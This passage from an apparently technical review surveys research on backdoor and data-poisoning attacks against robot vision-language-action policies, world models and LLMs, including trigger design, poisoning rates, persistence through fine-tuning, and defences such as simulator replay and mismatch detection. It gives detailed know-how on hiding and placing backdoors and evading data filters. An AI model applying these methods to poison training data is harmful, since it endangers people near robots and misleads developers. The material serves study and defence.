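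*Robot Collapse* (2024) introduced TrojanRobot, an attack that tampered with the part of the system that interprets camera images rather than with demonstrations. Triggered by everyday objects, the attack worked on a physical robot with little loss of normal performance. It showed early on that a backdoor could work outside a simulator, but an attacker needs access to the robot's software, so we can infer little from it about what a contributor of episodes could do. Similarly, in work for the 2026 robotics conference IROS, researchers at Binghamton University put a backdoor in a language model that plans a robot's steps, not in the demonstrations from which a policy learns to move.

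### Drifting off course

*SilentDrift* exploits the way many policies produce an action chunk. Within a chunk, each action is often a small movement relative to the last position, such as "2 millimetres to the left". If the attacker adds an error $\delta_i$ to action $i$ of a chunk with $K$ actions, the arm's final position is wrong by

$$E=\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\delta_i$$

When each action specifies a movement relative to the robot's current position, errors of 1 millimetre in the same direction add up to 5 centimetres after 50 actions. That is enough for the robot to miss a cup or put it down over the edge of a table. If each action specified a point in space instead, an error in one would not carry over to the next.

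The policy cannot correct the drift until its next prediction, so Xu and colleagues varied how many actions the robot executed between predictions. The attack worked considerably better with four actions than with one, and larger chunks strengthened it further until the effect levelled off. Executing fewer actions at a time therefore offers some protection, but the attack had already gained much of its strength at four actions.

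The poisoned episodes in this attack are ordinary successful demonstrations with a small mark added to the image and the recorded actions gradually altered as the gripper nears the object. Without the mark, two policies trained this way, π0 and the smaller VLA-Adapter, had success rates of 92.4% and 95.3% on LIBERO, within about a percentage point of their unpoisoned versions. With the mark, both rates fell to roughly 6–7%, a relative drop of about 93%.

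The change is gradual so that the motion has no sudden jerk for an automatic filter to catch. Abrupt errors made the robot fail about equally often, so the smoothness helps only with concealment. Xu and colleagues describe the poisoned motion as indistinguishable to human evaluators and illustrate this with example frames and a plotted path. Their claim is plausible if the evaluators only watch the video, because the images still come from a successful demonstration. But the recorded actions no longer match the motion in those images, so comparing the two might reveal the tampering.

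The experiment took place entirely in simulation, where the team could place the mark in the camera image at exactly the right moment. To attack a physical robot, someone would need access to the camera feed or a way to make an object appear just as the gripper approached. This is a serious obstacle, but if someone overcame it, the attack could be hard to recognise, because a robot that narrowly misses looks poorly calibrated. Its owner might recalibrate the arm and never suspect the training data.

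### Carrying out a different task

The attacks that give the attacker the most control make the policy ignore the user's request and competently do something else. *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes one such attack, called GoBA. Human operators recorded demonstrations with a simulated arm in scenes containing a box with a toxic warning label. The instruction still asked for the normal task, such as putting soup in a basket, but the operators picked up the box and put it on the right side of the table. These episodes made up 10% of the training data.

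According to the paper's abstract, the robot achieved the attacker's goal in 97.0% of triggered runs, but that figure is the average for π0. OpenVLA averaged 58.4%. Both models almost always failed at the user's task when the box was present, and neither lost appreciable accuracy when it was absent.

Zhou and colleagues explain the gap between the models by sorting each triggered run by whether the robot touches nothing, tries but fails to reach the attacker's goal, or reaches it. OpenVLA touched nothing in at most about 6% of runs on any suite, but tried and failed in 33–41%. The model had therefore learned the attacker's goal but often lacked the skill to reach it, which fits with its lower scores on ordinary tasks.

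A failed attempt may still be dangerous. In a separate test with a knife as the trigger object, OpenVLA completed the attacker's task in only 25.6% of runs and tried but failed in another 59.0%, because a knife is hard to grasp. By the usual measure, this was the weakest of the attacks with different objects. But a knife that the robot keeps fumbling or drops could be more dangerous to someone standing nearby than one it puts down neatly.

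A target success rate also doesn't show how noticeable the substitution is. In another version of the attack, the robot picked up the object the user had asked for but put it in the wrong place. This worked in 49.3% of runs, compared with 62.3% when the attacker changed both the object and the destination. Zhou and colleagues regard the attack with the lower rate as unsuccessful. But a robot that puts the right medicine in the wrong tray half the time is a serious hazard, and at first it would seem to be obeying.

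All of GoBA's results come from simulation. Li and colleagues tested their similar attack, BackdoorVLA, on a physical arm as well as in simulation. They added both a trigger word and a trigger object to 4% of the demonstrations, and replaced the recorded motion with that of another task. In simulation, the target success rate was 75% for OpenVLA, 52% for SpatialVLA and 48% for π0-FAST, a version of π0 that represents actions as discrete symbols.

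The physical test used two backdoored versions of π0-FAST on a Franka arm. When the trigger was present, one was meant to put a piece of fried chicken in a rubbish bin and the other to put it on a plate. They achieved the attacker's goal in 50% of trials on average, against a clean success rate of 60%. The attack had a similar success rate on the same kind of model in simulation. The robot's general competence may have limited the attack more than the strength of the backdoor did. If so, such attacks will become more reliable as policies improve.

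That would also fit GoBA, which worked better on the more capable π0. It conflicts somewhat with a claim in *FlowHijack*, where An, Luo and colleagues present a backdoor designed specifically for flow-matching models. They state that existing attacks on models that output discrete symbols cannot be applied directly to flow-matching models. This may hold for attacks that alter the training procedure, but Zhou and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both successfully attacked π0 just by adding poisoned episodes. Bühler and Schutera did the same with smolVLA, another flow-matching model.

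### Words, objects and starting positions

Only Li and colleagues compared words and objects as triggers under otherwise similar conditions. Across their three models in simulation, a word alone led to the attacker's task in 66.7% of runs, an object alone in 46.2%, and both together in 58.4%. Adding an object to the word therefore made the attack weaker. Li and colleagues suggest that the two triggers interfere with each other during training.

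The largest difference was on LIBERO's Goal suite, where OpenVLA did the attacker's task in every run when the trigger was a word but in only 5.3% of runs when it was an object. On the Object suite, the object trigger worked in 98.9% of runs. This may be because policies learn to rely on the words in the Goal suite and on the scene in the Object suite. But that can't be the whole explanation, since π0-FAST did the attacker's task in only 11.7% of runs on the Goal suite even with a word trigger.

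Object triggers can also be specific. Zhou and colleagues trained OpenVLA with a packet of cookies as the trigger and found that packets of a different size usually had no effect. Extra packets in the scene reduced the target success rate, by as much as 35 points when one stood close to the original. A common object might therefore be an unreliable trigger in a cluttered kitchen. But a packet with a thousandth of the original volume, about a tenth as long in each direction, worked as well as the full-sized one when the policy had trained with it, and a person looking through the recordings could easily miss a packet that small.

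A starting position is invisible in a different sense, because it adds nothing to the scene or the instruction. If the position is very close to normal, the clean episodes contain nearly the same situation with the correct action, so they contradict the backdoor, as the ordinary uses of a trigger word did in the drawer example. But if it is far from normal, people may notice that the arm looks wrong. Guo and colleagues used an automated search to find positions that looked natural but still worked. They also note that the same mechanism could serve as a watermark to show whether someone trained a model on a particular dataset.

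The triggers also require different kinds of access once the robot is in use. An attacker using a trigger word has to get it into the instruction, for instance through an app that passes on commands. A trigger object has to be in view of the camera, and a visitor could bring it into the room. If the trigger is the robot's starting position, someone usually has to handle the robot or its controls to set it. Guo and colleagues imagine a maintenance technician, who would have a legitimate reason to move the joints.

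An attacker doesn't always need this access, because a trigger can appear by chance. If the trigger is a common word or an ordinary mug, the owner may supply it months after the attacker uploaded the episodes. The attacker can't predict when or in whose home the robot will fail. This is a drawback if they want to harm a particular person, but it may not matter if they want to discredit a dataset or a manufacturer.

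## How much poisoned data does an attack need?

Three poisoned episodes among 323 were enough to make smolVLA stop whenever its input contained an invented word. At about the same rate, 1%, poisoned demonstrations alone rarely make a robot carry out a whole task the attacker chose, but an attacker who also runs the training usually succeeds. A poisoning rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the attacker's goal and level of access.

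### Disrupting a task and replacing it

Huang and colleagues made the broadest comparison at a fixed rate, with five poisoned demonstrations in about 500 for each LIBERO suite. The instruction stayed the same, but the arm picked up a trigger object, usually a cup, and put it somewhere the attacker had chosen, usually on a plate.

They first trained four models in the ordinary way on a mix of clean and poisoned episodes, with triggers modelled on GoBA (an object) and BackdoorVLA-VT (an object and a word). They then attacked the same models with their own method, which requires the attacker to control the training. Each cell in the table shows the target success rate, followed by how often the triggered robot failed at the user's task, both averaged over the four suites.

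| Model | GoBA | BackdoorVLA-VT | Huang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 7.7% / 94.2% | 10.6% / 93.7% | 75.3% / 98.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 17.2% / 79.5% | 16.8% / 70.3% | 79.0% / 94.7% |
| π0 | 13.3% / 73.3% | 17.9% / 74.8% | 78.3% / 91.1% |
| π0.5 | 13.9% / 73.9% | 16.6% / 72.3% | 80.3% / 89.1% |

With ordinary training, the robots failed at the user's task in 70–94% of runs with the trigger but completed the attacker's task in only 8–18%. The same policies failed in 9–32% of runs without the trigger, so the trigger raised the failure rate by 52–63 percentage points. There were exceptions, such as the GoBA version of OpenVLA-OFT on the Long suite, which failed in 43.4% of runs with the trigger and 41.8% without it. On average, though, five poisoned episodes per suite caused serious disruption even when the attacker had no control over training.

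Huang and colleagues also recorded how far the robot got through the attacker's task before failing. For OpenVLA-OFT on the Spatial suite, the arm nearly always approached the trigger object. With GoBA, the share of runs still on course fell by 49.8 percentage points between lifting the object and releasing it. With BackdoorVLA-VT, it fell by 45 points between releasing the object and placing it stably. GoBA's target success rate on this suite was only 7.6%, but in many more runs the robot picked up the wrong object and then failed to put it down as the attacker intended.

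Stopping a robot takes less poisoned data than steering it through a task because the correct response when stopping is the same in every scene. Each poisoned episode in the smolVLA experiment taught the same arm position, so the policy could learn it without using the images. Steering requires the policy to choose different movements as the scene changes, and an early mistake disrupts the later steps. If a task has five stages and the policy completes each one 70% of the time, it completes the whole task in $0.7^5$, or about 17%, of runs. An attacker who only wants the user's task to fail can benefit from a mistake at any stage.

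### Scarce examples and competing updates

Huang and colleagues give two reasons why ordinary attacks are weak at 1%. One is that the training data contains too few examples of the attacker's target task, which had only five demonstrations per suite, a tenth as many as each ordinary task. In the Spatial suite, these came from five of the ten tasks, so the policy had to generalise the behaviour to the other five, whose demonstrations never included the trigger.

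The other reason is interference from the clean episodes. Unlike the policy in the drawer example, a real network uses the same weights for normal and triggered behaviour, so an update that improves one can damage the other.

Training adjusts the weights using gradients, which point in the direction that increases the error fastest. Each update takes a small step the opposite way. Let $g_c$ be the average gradient from clean episodes, $g_p$ the average gradient from poisoned episodes, $\rho$ the poisoning rate and $\eta$ the step size. One update changes the error on the poisoned episodes by approximately

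$$-\eta\left[(1-\rho)\,g_c\cdot g_p+\rho\,\lVert g_p\rVert^2\right]$$

Training on clean episodes helps the model learn the backdoor when the two gradients point in similar directions, and hinders it when they point in opposing directions, making the product $g_c\cdot g_p$ negative. Huang and colleagues found such a conflict in 68% of their measurements on OpenVLA-OFT with ordinary training. The average cosine between the gradients was −0.103, on a scale from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.

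With that cosine and a poisoning rate of 1%, an update reduces the error on the poisoned episodes only if their gradient is more than about ten times as long as the clean one. At 10%, it need only be about as long. This is a simplification, since the gradients' directions and lengths vary during training. For instance, the clean gradient tends to shrink as the policy gets better at the ordinary tasks, which gives the poisoned episodes more influence. But it shows that raising the poisoning rate, besides supplying more examples, can determine whether an update reduces the error on the poisoned episodes at all.

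Results at higher poisoning rates fit this explanation. In their developers' own tests, GoBA with 10% poisoning and BackdoorVLA with 4% had far higher target success on OpenVLA than they did here. The triggers and target tasks differed, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the extra poison. Huang and colleagues varied the rate within one set-up, OpenVLA-OFT on the Spatial suite, and found that both attacks became stronger as the rate rose, though clean success often fell.

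### What control over training adds

Huang and colleagues' method combines a tailored trigger with separate updates for clean and poisoned episodes, and averages 78.2% target success across the four models. The attacker must control the training to separate the updates.

Tailoring the trigger seems to matter more than separating the updates. Huang and colleagues tested each part without the other on OpenVLA-OFT and the Spatial suite. Separate updates with an untailored trigger gave 20.4% target success, while a tailored trigger with ordinary shared updates gave 68.8%. The full method gave 86.4%. Separating the updates also helped preserve normal performance, as clean success was 95.2% with the full method and 89.2% with shared updates.

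Many base models are public, so a data-only attacker could tailor a trigger to a downloaded copy and then contribute episodes that contain it. Such an attacker might exceed the 8–18% range. But the 68.8% result does not prove that the attack would work on someone else's training run. Huang and colleagues tailored the trigger to the same model they then trained, and their training may have included extra terms to direct the model's attention, which an ordinary developer would not use. Nobody seems to have tested a tailored trigger on a model that another team trained independently.

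The comparison with GoBA and BackdoorVLA-VT is also uneven. For OpenVLA-OFT, those two attacks started from general OpenVLA weights, while Huang and colleagues' method started from a model already trained extensively on clean data. This may explain why the GoBA version completed only 58.2% of Long tasks without the trigger, compared with 90.2% for Huang and colleagues' version, since five poisoned episodes are unlikely to have done that much damage. But a lack of general skill can't explain the whole gap in target success, because the GoBA version of π0 had 94.6% clean success on the Spatial suite and only 10.4% target success.

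Huang and colleagues also tried their method on a physical arm, training π0.5 on 200 clean and two poisoned demonstrations for each of four tasks. In 80 trials with the trigger, the arm completed the attacker's task 46 times and failed at the user's task 72 times. Without the trigger, its success rate was 60%, close to the unpoisoned policy's 62.5%. The physical test did not include the ordinary attacks, so it does not show how well two poisoned demonstrations per task would work for an attacker who does not control the training.

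### Backdoors built into the model

An attacker who controls the training may not need demonstrations of bad behaviour. The attack in *BadVLA* first retrains the part of the model that interprets images so that its output changes greatly when the trigger appears. The similarity between outputs with and without the trigger fell from 0.98 to 0.21. The attacker then freezes that part and trains the rest of the model only on clean data. When the trigger appears, the rest of the model receives input unlike anything in its training, and the arm gradually goes off course.

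The same study tried simple data poisoning by pairing a visual trigger with random actions. The resulting policy failed every task, even without the trigger. *BadVLA* treats this as evidence that conventional poisoning does not suit VLA models. The smolVLA result contradicts such a broad conclusion, and random actions are a poor test because they are inconsistent.

In the FlowHijack attack, An and colleagues poisoned five of the 50 demonstrations for each task and also changed the training objective. The attack targets the way π0 turns random noise into a movement. The altered objective trains the model to redirect the early part of this process when the trigger is present, while the later part still smooths the motion. With inconspicuous triggers, such as a cup turned upside down, the robot failed in 58–100% of triggered runs, depending on the suite and the version of the attack.

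An adapted version of BadVLA had success rates of only 11–71% with the same kinds of trigger. An and colleagues suggest that a vision model learns to treat an upright and an upturned cup as nearly the same, which hinders an attack that tries to separate them. So even full control of the training does not make every trigger effective.

### Whether clean fine-tuning removes the backdoor

A team that downloads a base model usually fine-tunes it on its own episodes, which may overwrite a backdoor. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that the parts of a model that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less during fine-tuning than the parts that read the robot's joint state and output its actions. The paper's attack, INFUSE, puts the backdoor in the stable parts before the model is released. The attacker has no access to the users' data or training.

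How well a backdoor survived fine-tuning depended heavily on its location in the model. The team implanted backdoors in OpenVLA and then fine-tuned it on clean LIBERO data, as a user would. Attacks then succeeded 95.3% of the time when the backdoor was in the parts that change little during fine-tuning, 42.2% when it was spread over the whole model, and 10.8% when it was in the parts that change most. INFUSE also had an 85.9% success rate on π0.5.

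These scores measure the relative fall in task success when the trigger appears, with a deduction if normal performance also suffers. They do not measure whether the robot completed a task chosen by the attacker. In the physical test on a Franka arm, INFUSE scored 79.8%. With the trigger object present, the backdoor reduced success from about 29% of trials to about 5%. This is a strong effect, but the unpoisoned policy already failed most of those trials.

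The other model-based attacks weakened under clean fine-tuning without disappearing:

| Attack and suite | Clean fine-tuning | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues' method, Spatial | 5,000 steps | 86.4% | 73.4% |
| FlowHijack, Goal | 10,000 steps | 100% | 67.7% |
| FlowHijack, Spatial | 10,000 steps | 73.3% | 55.6% |

Huang and colleagues count an attack as successful when the robot completes the attacker's task. Their method's clean success also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2%, so part of the decline in attack success may reflect a general loss of skill. FlowHijack's figures measure failure at the user's task, and its clean success did not fall. More training had a diminishing effect. On the Goal suite, attack success had fallen to 69.8% after 5,000 steps, and another 5,000 steps lowered it by only about two percentage points.

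Evidence conflicts on whether BadVLA's backdoor survives later fine-tuning. Its developers fine-tuned backdoored models on other LIBERO suites and reported average attack success of 91–98%. In the INFUSE tests, Zhou, Wei and colleagues measured BadVLA's attack success after clean fine-tuning at 31.7% on OpenVLA and 45.2% on π0.5. The results may differ because BadVLA's developers kept the image-processing part frozen during the later fine-tuning, as they had when building the backdoor, so that the new data could not change it. The INFUSE tests also come from a competing team. Until someone repeats both procedures, a developer can't assume that fine-tuning a suspect model will make it safe.

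### A fixed number or a fixed share?

Larger public datasets are harder to poison if an attacker needs to control a certain share of the episodes, because that share then amounts to more episodes. But if a fixed number of poisoned episodes is enough, adding clean data doesn't protect the dataset and makes the poisoned episodes harder to find.

The best evidence comes from language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035%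 of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The attack's success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples and little on the amount of clean data, as in the drawer calculation.

No equivalent result is known for robots. The experiments with very few poisoned episodes all poisoned about 1% of the data: three episodes in 323 for smolVLA, five in 500 for the LIBERO comparison, and two in 202 for each task on the physical arm. Because the shares were so similar, these experiments can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned episodes from the effect of their share. That would require keeping the poisoned episodes fixed and adding more clean ones, as Souly and colleagues did with text.

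Bühler and Schutera leave open whether an attack needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of episodes, and the difference is already large for the LeRobot community collection of 22,900 episodes. They calculate that a 1% share would be about 230 poisoned episodes. If the number is fixed, three would be enough, or 0.013% of the collection. The collection's datasets average about 48 episodes each, so an attacker would have to fill almost five of them to reach 230, but could put three episodes in a single upload. The figure of three comes from an experiment with one arm, one task and an attack that only stops the robot, so it doesn't show how many episodes a more ambitious attack would need.

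The length of training could decide part of the question. If training makes $U$ updates with $B$ examples each, and draws examples at random from episodes of similar length, the expected number of poisoned examples it uses is

$$U B \rho$$

For their ordinary OpenVLA-OFT attacks, Huang and colleagues trained models for 50,000 updates with eight examples each, or 400,000 examples in total. At 1% poisoning, about 4,000 of those come from poisoned episodes, whatever the size of the dataset. With three poisoned episodes in the community collection, only about 52 examples would come from them. If the developer lengthened training in proportion to the amount of data, the three episodes would appear as often as they do in a small dataset. Souly and colleagues trained their larger models for longer, which helped keep exposure to the poison constant, but a robotics team with a fixed computing budget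 might not train for longer.

The number of poisoned episodes an attacker needs might grow with the range of tasks, rooms and robots in the dataset, even if it does not grow with the number of clean recordings of each. A poisoned language model can produce gibberish after almost any text, but a harmful movement has to suit the robot and the scene. In *SilentDrift*, the attack became much weaker when some tasks had no poisoned episode. An episode in the LeRobot collection averages about 460 frames, so three episodes supply well over a thousand training examples but show at most three scenes.

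Poison in a large community collection may also be less effective if developers use the collection only to train a base model. Users then fine-tune that model on their own data, and an attacker who can only contribute data cannot choose which parts of the network will hold the backdoor. In Zhou, Wei and colleagues' tests, a simple data-poisoning attack scored only 7.8% after clean fine-tuning. Even if three episodes could corrupt the base model, fine-tuning might remove most of the effect before anyone used the robot. No later training weakens episodes that enter the final fine-tuning set, and that set is often small enough for three episodes to make up 1% of it.

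## Can safe-looking recordings poison synthetic training data?

Safe-looking recordings can poison synthetic training data, at least in simple simulations. The attacks described so far put the bad behaviour into the training episodes, where a careful reviewer might find it. When a developer uses a world model to generate more episodes, an attacker can instead supply recordings that show only safe behaviour but contain small image changes that distort the generated episodes. Researchers have built a working backdoor this way only in small simulated control tasks, not yet in a VLA model.

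### How developers multiply demonstrations

*DreamGen* (Jang, Ye et al., 2025) describes a method that suits VLA models. Developers first fine-tune a general video model on teleoperated episodes so that it learns how their robot moves. They then use it as a text-conditioned world model, which takes a starting photograph of a scene and a written instruction and generates a video of the robot doing the task. The video contains no actions, so a second network, called an inverse dynamics model, estimates the movements that would take the robot from one frame to a later one. The instruction, video and estimated actions together make a synthetic episode.

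In a simulated benchmark, the policy kept improving as Jang and colleagues added synthetic episodes, up to 333 times the number of human demonstrations. On a physical Franka arm, they added 100 synthetic episodes to 10 real ones for each of three tasks, and average success rose from 23% to 37%. Training sampled equally from the real and synthetic episodes, so the world model supplied half of the training samples.

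An action-conditioned world model takes an action as input instead of an instruction and predicts what the robot will observe next, so it can replace a simulator. Developers can use it for reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error to earn more reward, or have a person operate the simulated robot to record more demonstrations.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* that one compromised generator can contaminate policies whose developers never handled the original poisoned data. Generating synthetic data can increase the number of poisoned episodes while lowering their share of the dataset. Suppose an attacker has altered 5 of 500 starting images, the developer generates 20 videos from each image, and a fifth of the videos from altered images are dangerous. The developer then has 20 dangerous episodes among 10,000. The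 number of poisoned items has grown from 5 to 20, but their share has fallen from 1% to 0.2%, so the attacker gains only if the number matters more than the share.

### Hijacking the instruction

*Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) considers a malicious supplier of teleoperation data. The supplier can change the images in an episode but not the actions, and cannot choose the instructions the developer will later give the world model. A policy trained directly on the supplied episodes must be safe and effective. The danger arises only when the developer uses the altered images as starting frames.

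In the attack on text-conditioned models, the supplier makes small colour changes across the image, calculated to make the world model process a safe instruction much as it would a dangerous one. A developer might ask for a video of the arm putting a toy train in a gift box and get one of it packing a bomb.

Rathbun and colleagues tested this on Cosmos-Predict 2.5, a publicly available NVIDIA world model that they had fine-tuned on LIBERO. They built three simulated scenes and made three versions of each, with a different hazard in each version. The gift-box scene had a bomb, dynamite or a gun, the stove scene had oil or cardboard packaging that the arm should keep off the heat, and the microwave scene had a metal object that should stay off the plate. For each object and condition, they generated 20 videos from five altered inputs and judged them by eye. The table shows how often the videos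 showed the dangerous action, averaged over their results for individual objects.

| Camera position | Instruction | Gift box | Stove | Microwave | All nine objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | Vague | 57% | 35% | 33% | 42% |
| Unfamiliar | Specific | 43% | 23% | 12% | 26% |
| Familiar | Vague | 27% | 2% | 17% | 15% |
| Familiar | Specific | 5% | 0% | 8% | 4% |

With unaltered images, the average was about 1% from either camera position. Instruction wording and camera position both affected the results, even though the specific instructions were only slightly more detailed (for example, "the blue and red toy train" instead of "the toy train") and the unfamiliar camera was very close to the familiar one. The gift-box scene, which least resembled the model's training data, was the easiest to manipulate overall.

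Results for single objects varied widely. With a vague instruction and the unfamiliar camera, the attack worked in every video with the gun but in only 5% of those with the oil. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to move the pan or coffee pot in stove scenes, and that this behaviour was hard to override. Under the safest conditions, the attack had no effect on most objects but still worked on the cheese grater in 25% of videos. Each figure comes from only five altered inputs, so the ranking of objects could easily change in a larger test.

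A developer can write specific instructions, but the supplier chooses the objects, the room and the camera position. A supplier could deliberately record scenes that the world model handles badly. Because buyers want variety, these unusual scenes might be a selling point.

Attacks that miss their target can still spoil the data. In many of the cases that Rathbun and colleagues counted as failures, the world model generated a new scene or made the requested object appear in the gripper. A policy trained on such videos would probably perform poorly.

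### From a dangerous video to a dangerous policy

Nobody has shown that these videos can corrupt a VLA model. Rathbun and colleagues found the generated episodes too poor to train one. Some videos showed impossible grasps, and the inverse dynamics model was unreliable in the new scenes. The researchers expect better videos to work, since directly poisoned demonstrations have already put backdoors in VLA models. But GoBA used consistent demonstrations made by humans. Generated videos that succeed a quarter of the time, in different ways, might teach a policy much less.

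The attacker also needs full access to the world model's internal calculations to work out how to alter the images. Rathbun and colleagues argue that this is realistic because most developers will use a public model, given that training Cosmos-Predict 2.5 took 4,096 high-end processors. However, they attacked a copy they had fine-tuned themselves. A supplier might have only the original public version, and the experiment doesn't show whether images altered for one version also work on another. The colour changes may also be visible, as Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge that they allowed relatively large ones.

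The source of the starting images also matters. Jang and colleagues photographed new scenes themselves for their physical robots, which would keep a supplier's altered frames out of the video generation step. A developer who generates videos from frames in purchased episodes lacks this protection.

The second attack, on action-conditioned models, did produce a backdoored policy. Its altered images contain a trigger. When the policy acts from such an image, the world model's predictions break down for most actions, making the task impossible, but stay normal for the action the attacker chose. Reinforcement learning therefore trains the policy to favour that action whenever the trigger is present, although no recording shows anyone taking it in a dangerous situation.

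Rathbun and colleagues altered 5% of the starting states for a simple navigation task with a single wall, and trained five policies in the world model. In the original simulator, the trigger sent the agent towards the bottom-right corner. Without it, the policies did as well as unpoisoned ones. A different world model, r2Dreamer, resisted the original attack and gave believable predictions even from pure noise. Rathbun and colleagues had to change the method and poison 25% of the starting states to affect policies trained in it. They also used images from DROID to disrupt the action-conditioned version of Cosmos, but trained no policy on the result. The evidence for a complete attack therefore comes from small control problems rather than robot manipulation.

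### Poisoning the world model's own training

An attacker can also corrupt the recordings a world model learns from. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider a developer who regularly fine-tunes a world model on newly collected data. The attacker changes some of the recorded outcomes but not the actions, so the model learns slightly wrong consequences. In most of their tests, an agent then planned by using the model to predict the results of several courses of action and choosing the one with the best predicted result.

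Hu and colleagues altered up to 10% of 5,000 recorded steps. The agent's average score fell by 4% to 25% across 12 simulated tasks. Random changes of a fixed size did less damage than the more elaborate method in ten of the tasks, but more in the other two. The attacker usually had full access to the model and aimed only to lower the score, not to produce a particular dangerous action.

The tested defences did badly. One check compared each recorded outcome with a clean model's prediction and added up the differences along the trajectory. On an object-pushing task, it caught 40% of the poisoned trajectories from an aggressive version of the attack, with false alarms on 6% of clean ones. When the attacker kept the changes close to the clean model's normal error, it caught only 8%, hardly better than chance.

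Another defence, TRIM, discards the most surprising steps during training. On a humanoid walking task, it made the attack more damaging. The average score was 866 for a clean model, 521 for a poisoned one and 183 for a poisoned one trained with TRIM, though scores varied greatly between runs of the task. Hu and colleagues suspect that TRIM discarded clean steps, which gave the poisoned ones more influence. A filter that removes unusual data can fail in this way whenever the attacker knows how it identifies unusual data.

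Monitoring the finished model gave a clearer sign of poisoning than inspecting the data. On the pushing task, the poisoned data looked almost normal, but the gap between predicted and actual outcomes rose from 8% to 17% after poisoning. But by the time monitoring can detect this, the agent is already acting on the bad predictions. Hu and colleagues do not claim that their attack would escape stronger detectors.

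The walking task also provides some evidence on whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters. The average score was 679 with 500 poisoned steps among 25,000 (2%), and 739 with 250 among 5,000 (5%). The attack did more damage with 500 poisoned steps, despite their smaller share, but scores varied between runs by much more than this difference. Adding clean data still weakened the attack, since 500 poisoned steps among 5,000 had lowered the score to 521.

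None of these experiments used the poisoned world model to generate demonstrations for a VLA model. A world model that makes wrong predictions would presumably pass its errors on to the demonstrations, but how far a policy trained on them would copy those errors is unknown.

An attacker who controls training can build a backdoor into a world model before releasing it. *When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) showed that a controller trained on clean data inside such a model could still inherit the backdoor. In the strongest cases, the trigger determined every action taken while it was visible. The model passed the developer's usual checks on clean data, though in the worst case normal task success fell by about a quarter, which an attentive team might notice. *TrojanWorld* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used an object in a simulated scene as the trigger and kept at least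 98.8% of normal performance. The researchers tried several ways to remove the backdoor, but none did so fully without harming normal behaviour.

### Checking the generated episodes

Checking the supplied recordings for dangerous behaviour would miss the attacks by Rathbun and colleagues, because the recordings contain none. The generated episodes also need inspection, but watching the videos can mislead a reviewer. In nearly all the successful attacks with the cheese grater, the grater turned into a safe item, such as a steak, just before the arm reached for it. A reviewer who saw the arm pick up a steak might approve the episode, although the same movement in the real scene would pick up the grater.

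Automatic checks have similar trouble. Rathbun and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL, a model that interprets images and text, 90 generated videos in which the arm picked up the dangerous object. It labelled about two thirds of them correctly, but only one in ten of the videos with the fork. The safety filter supplied with Cosmos-Predict 2.5 blocked neither the direct request "pick up the handgun" nor the hijacked videos.

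The *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026), on a general-purpose robot policy, describes using a vision-language model to find generated videos that depart from their instructions, then rewriting each instruction to match what the video shows. This is sensible for accidental errors because it makes mislabelled episodes usable. If a video had been hijacked, however, rewriting the instruction would correct the label but keep the dangerous demonstration. The policy might then do the dangerous task only when asked, which is an improvement, but the developer may not have wanted it to learn the task at all.

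Checking the actions catches faults that aren't visible in a plausible video. *RoboCurate* (2026) found that testing whether a video and its action labels agree selected better training data than filters that judge whether the video looks physically plausible. But the agreement test might miss a hijacked episode, because the inverse dynamics model derives the actions from the hijacked video, so the two could agree perfectly.

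*Grounded-Dreamer* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the scene in a physics simulator, replays the inferred actions there and keeps only the episodes that complete the intended task, so the check does not depend on how the video ends. In one example, the generated video showed a success, but the replay failed because the gripper was in the wrong place.

Leaving failed replays in the training set lowered π0.5's success rate on a physical Franka arm. Across seven tasks, the model succeeded in an average of 55% of trials when every training episode had passed the replay, 42% when a fifth had failed it, and 24% when half had failed it. The failures were ordinary generation errors, so the experiment doesn't measure protection against an attacker.

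Replay should still catch many hijacked episodes, because an arm that packs the bomb instead of the toy train fails the assigned task. Replay requires an accurate reconstruction of the scene, which is harder to obtain for a purchased recording than for one made at the developer's own table. The success rule also has to cover safety, or dangerous shortcuts will pass. If the team records the starting image of each episode, then when one fails it can recheck every other video generated from the same image.

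## How are mislabelled trajectories found and repaired?

Developers can replay generated episodes in a simulator to find those that perform the wrong task. Most collections of human demonstrations lack a simulated copy of each scene, so developers can instead compare each episode with others that look similar, or use a vision-language model to judge or rewrite its instruction based on the recording.

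### Why ordinary filters miss a wrong instruction

*From Foundation to Application* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) describes a filter that reduced about 90,000 hours of robot recordings to 50,000. It discards episodes with jerky motion or abnormal speeds, and those in which the robot barely moves more than 95% of the time. Human annotators also replay the recorded joint states over the video and remove episodes in which the two disagree. None of these checks uses the instruction, so a recording of a robot smoothly closing a drawer would pass even if it were labelled "open the drawer".

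The last step in Fang and colleagues' filter for community data was an automatic quality score, averaged over three episodes from each dataset. It rejected 438 of 1,660 datasets. A check like this can remove a bad dataset but will rarely find a single wrong label in an otherwise good dataset.

A wrong instruction is also harder to recognise than a clumsy movement. A reviewer who doesn't know the task can still see that a gripper closed on empty air. But to tell "rotate the red block left" from "rotate the red block right", the reviewer has to read the instruction, find the block and follow the motion in order. In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to detect such mismatches, using simulated demonstrations and giving half of them the instruction for a similar task. The model judged 90% of such pairs correctly, and 74% on real recordings after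 a little extra training.

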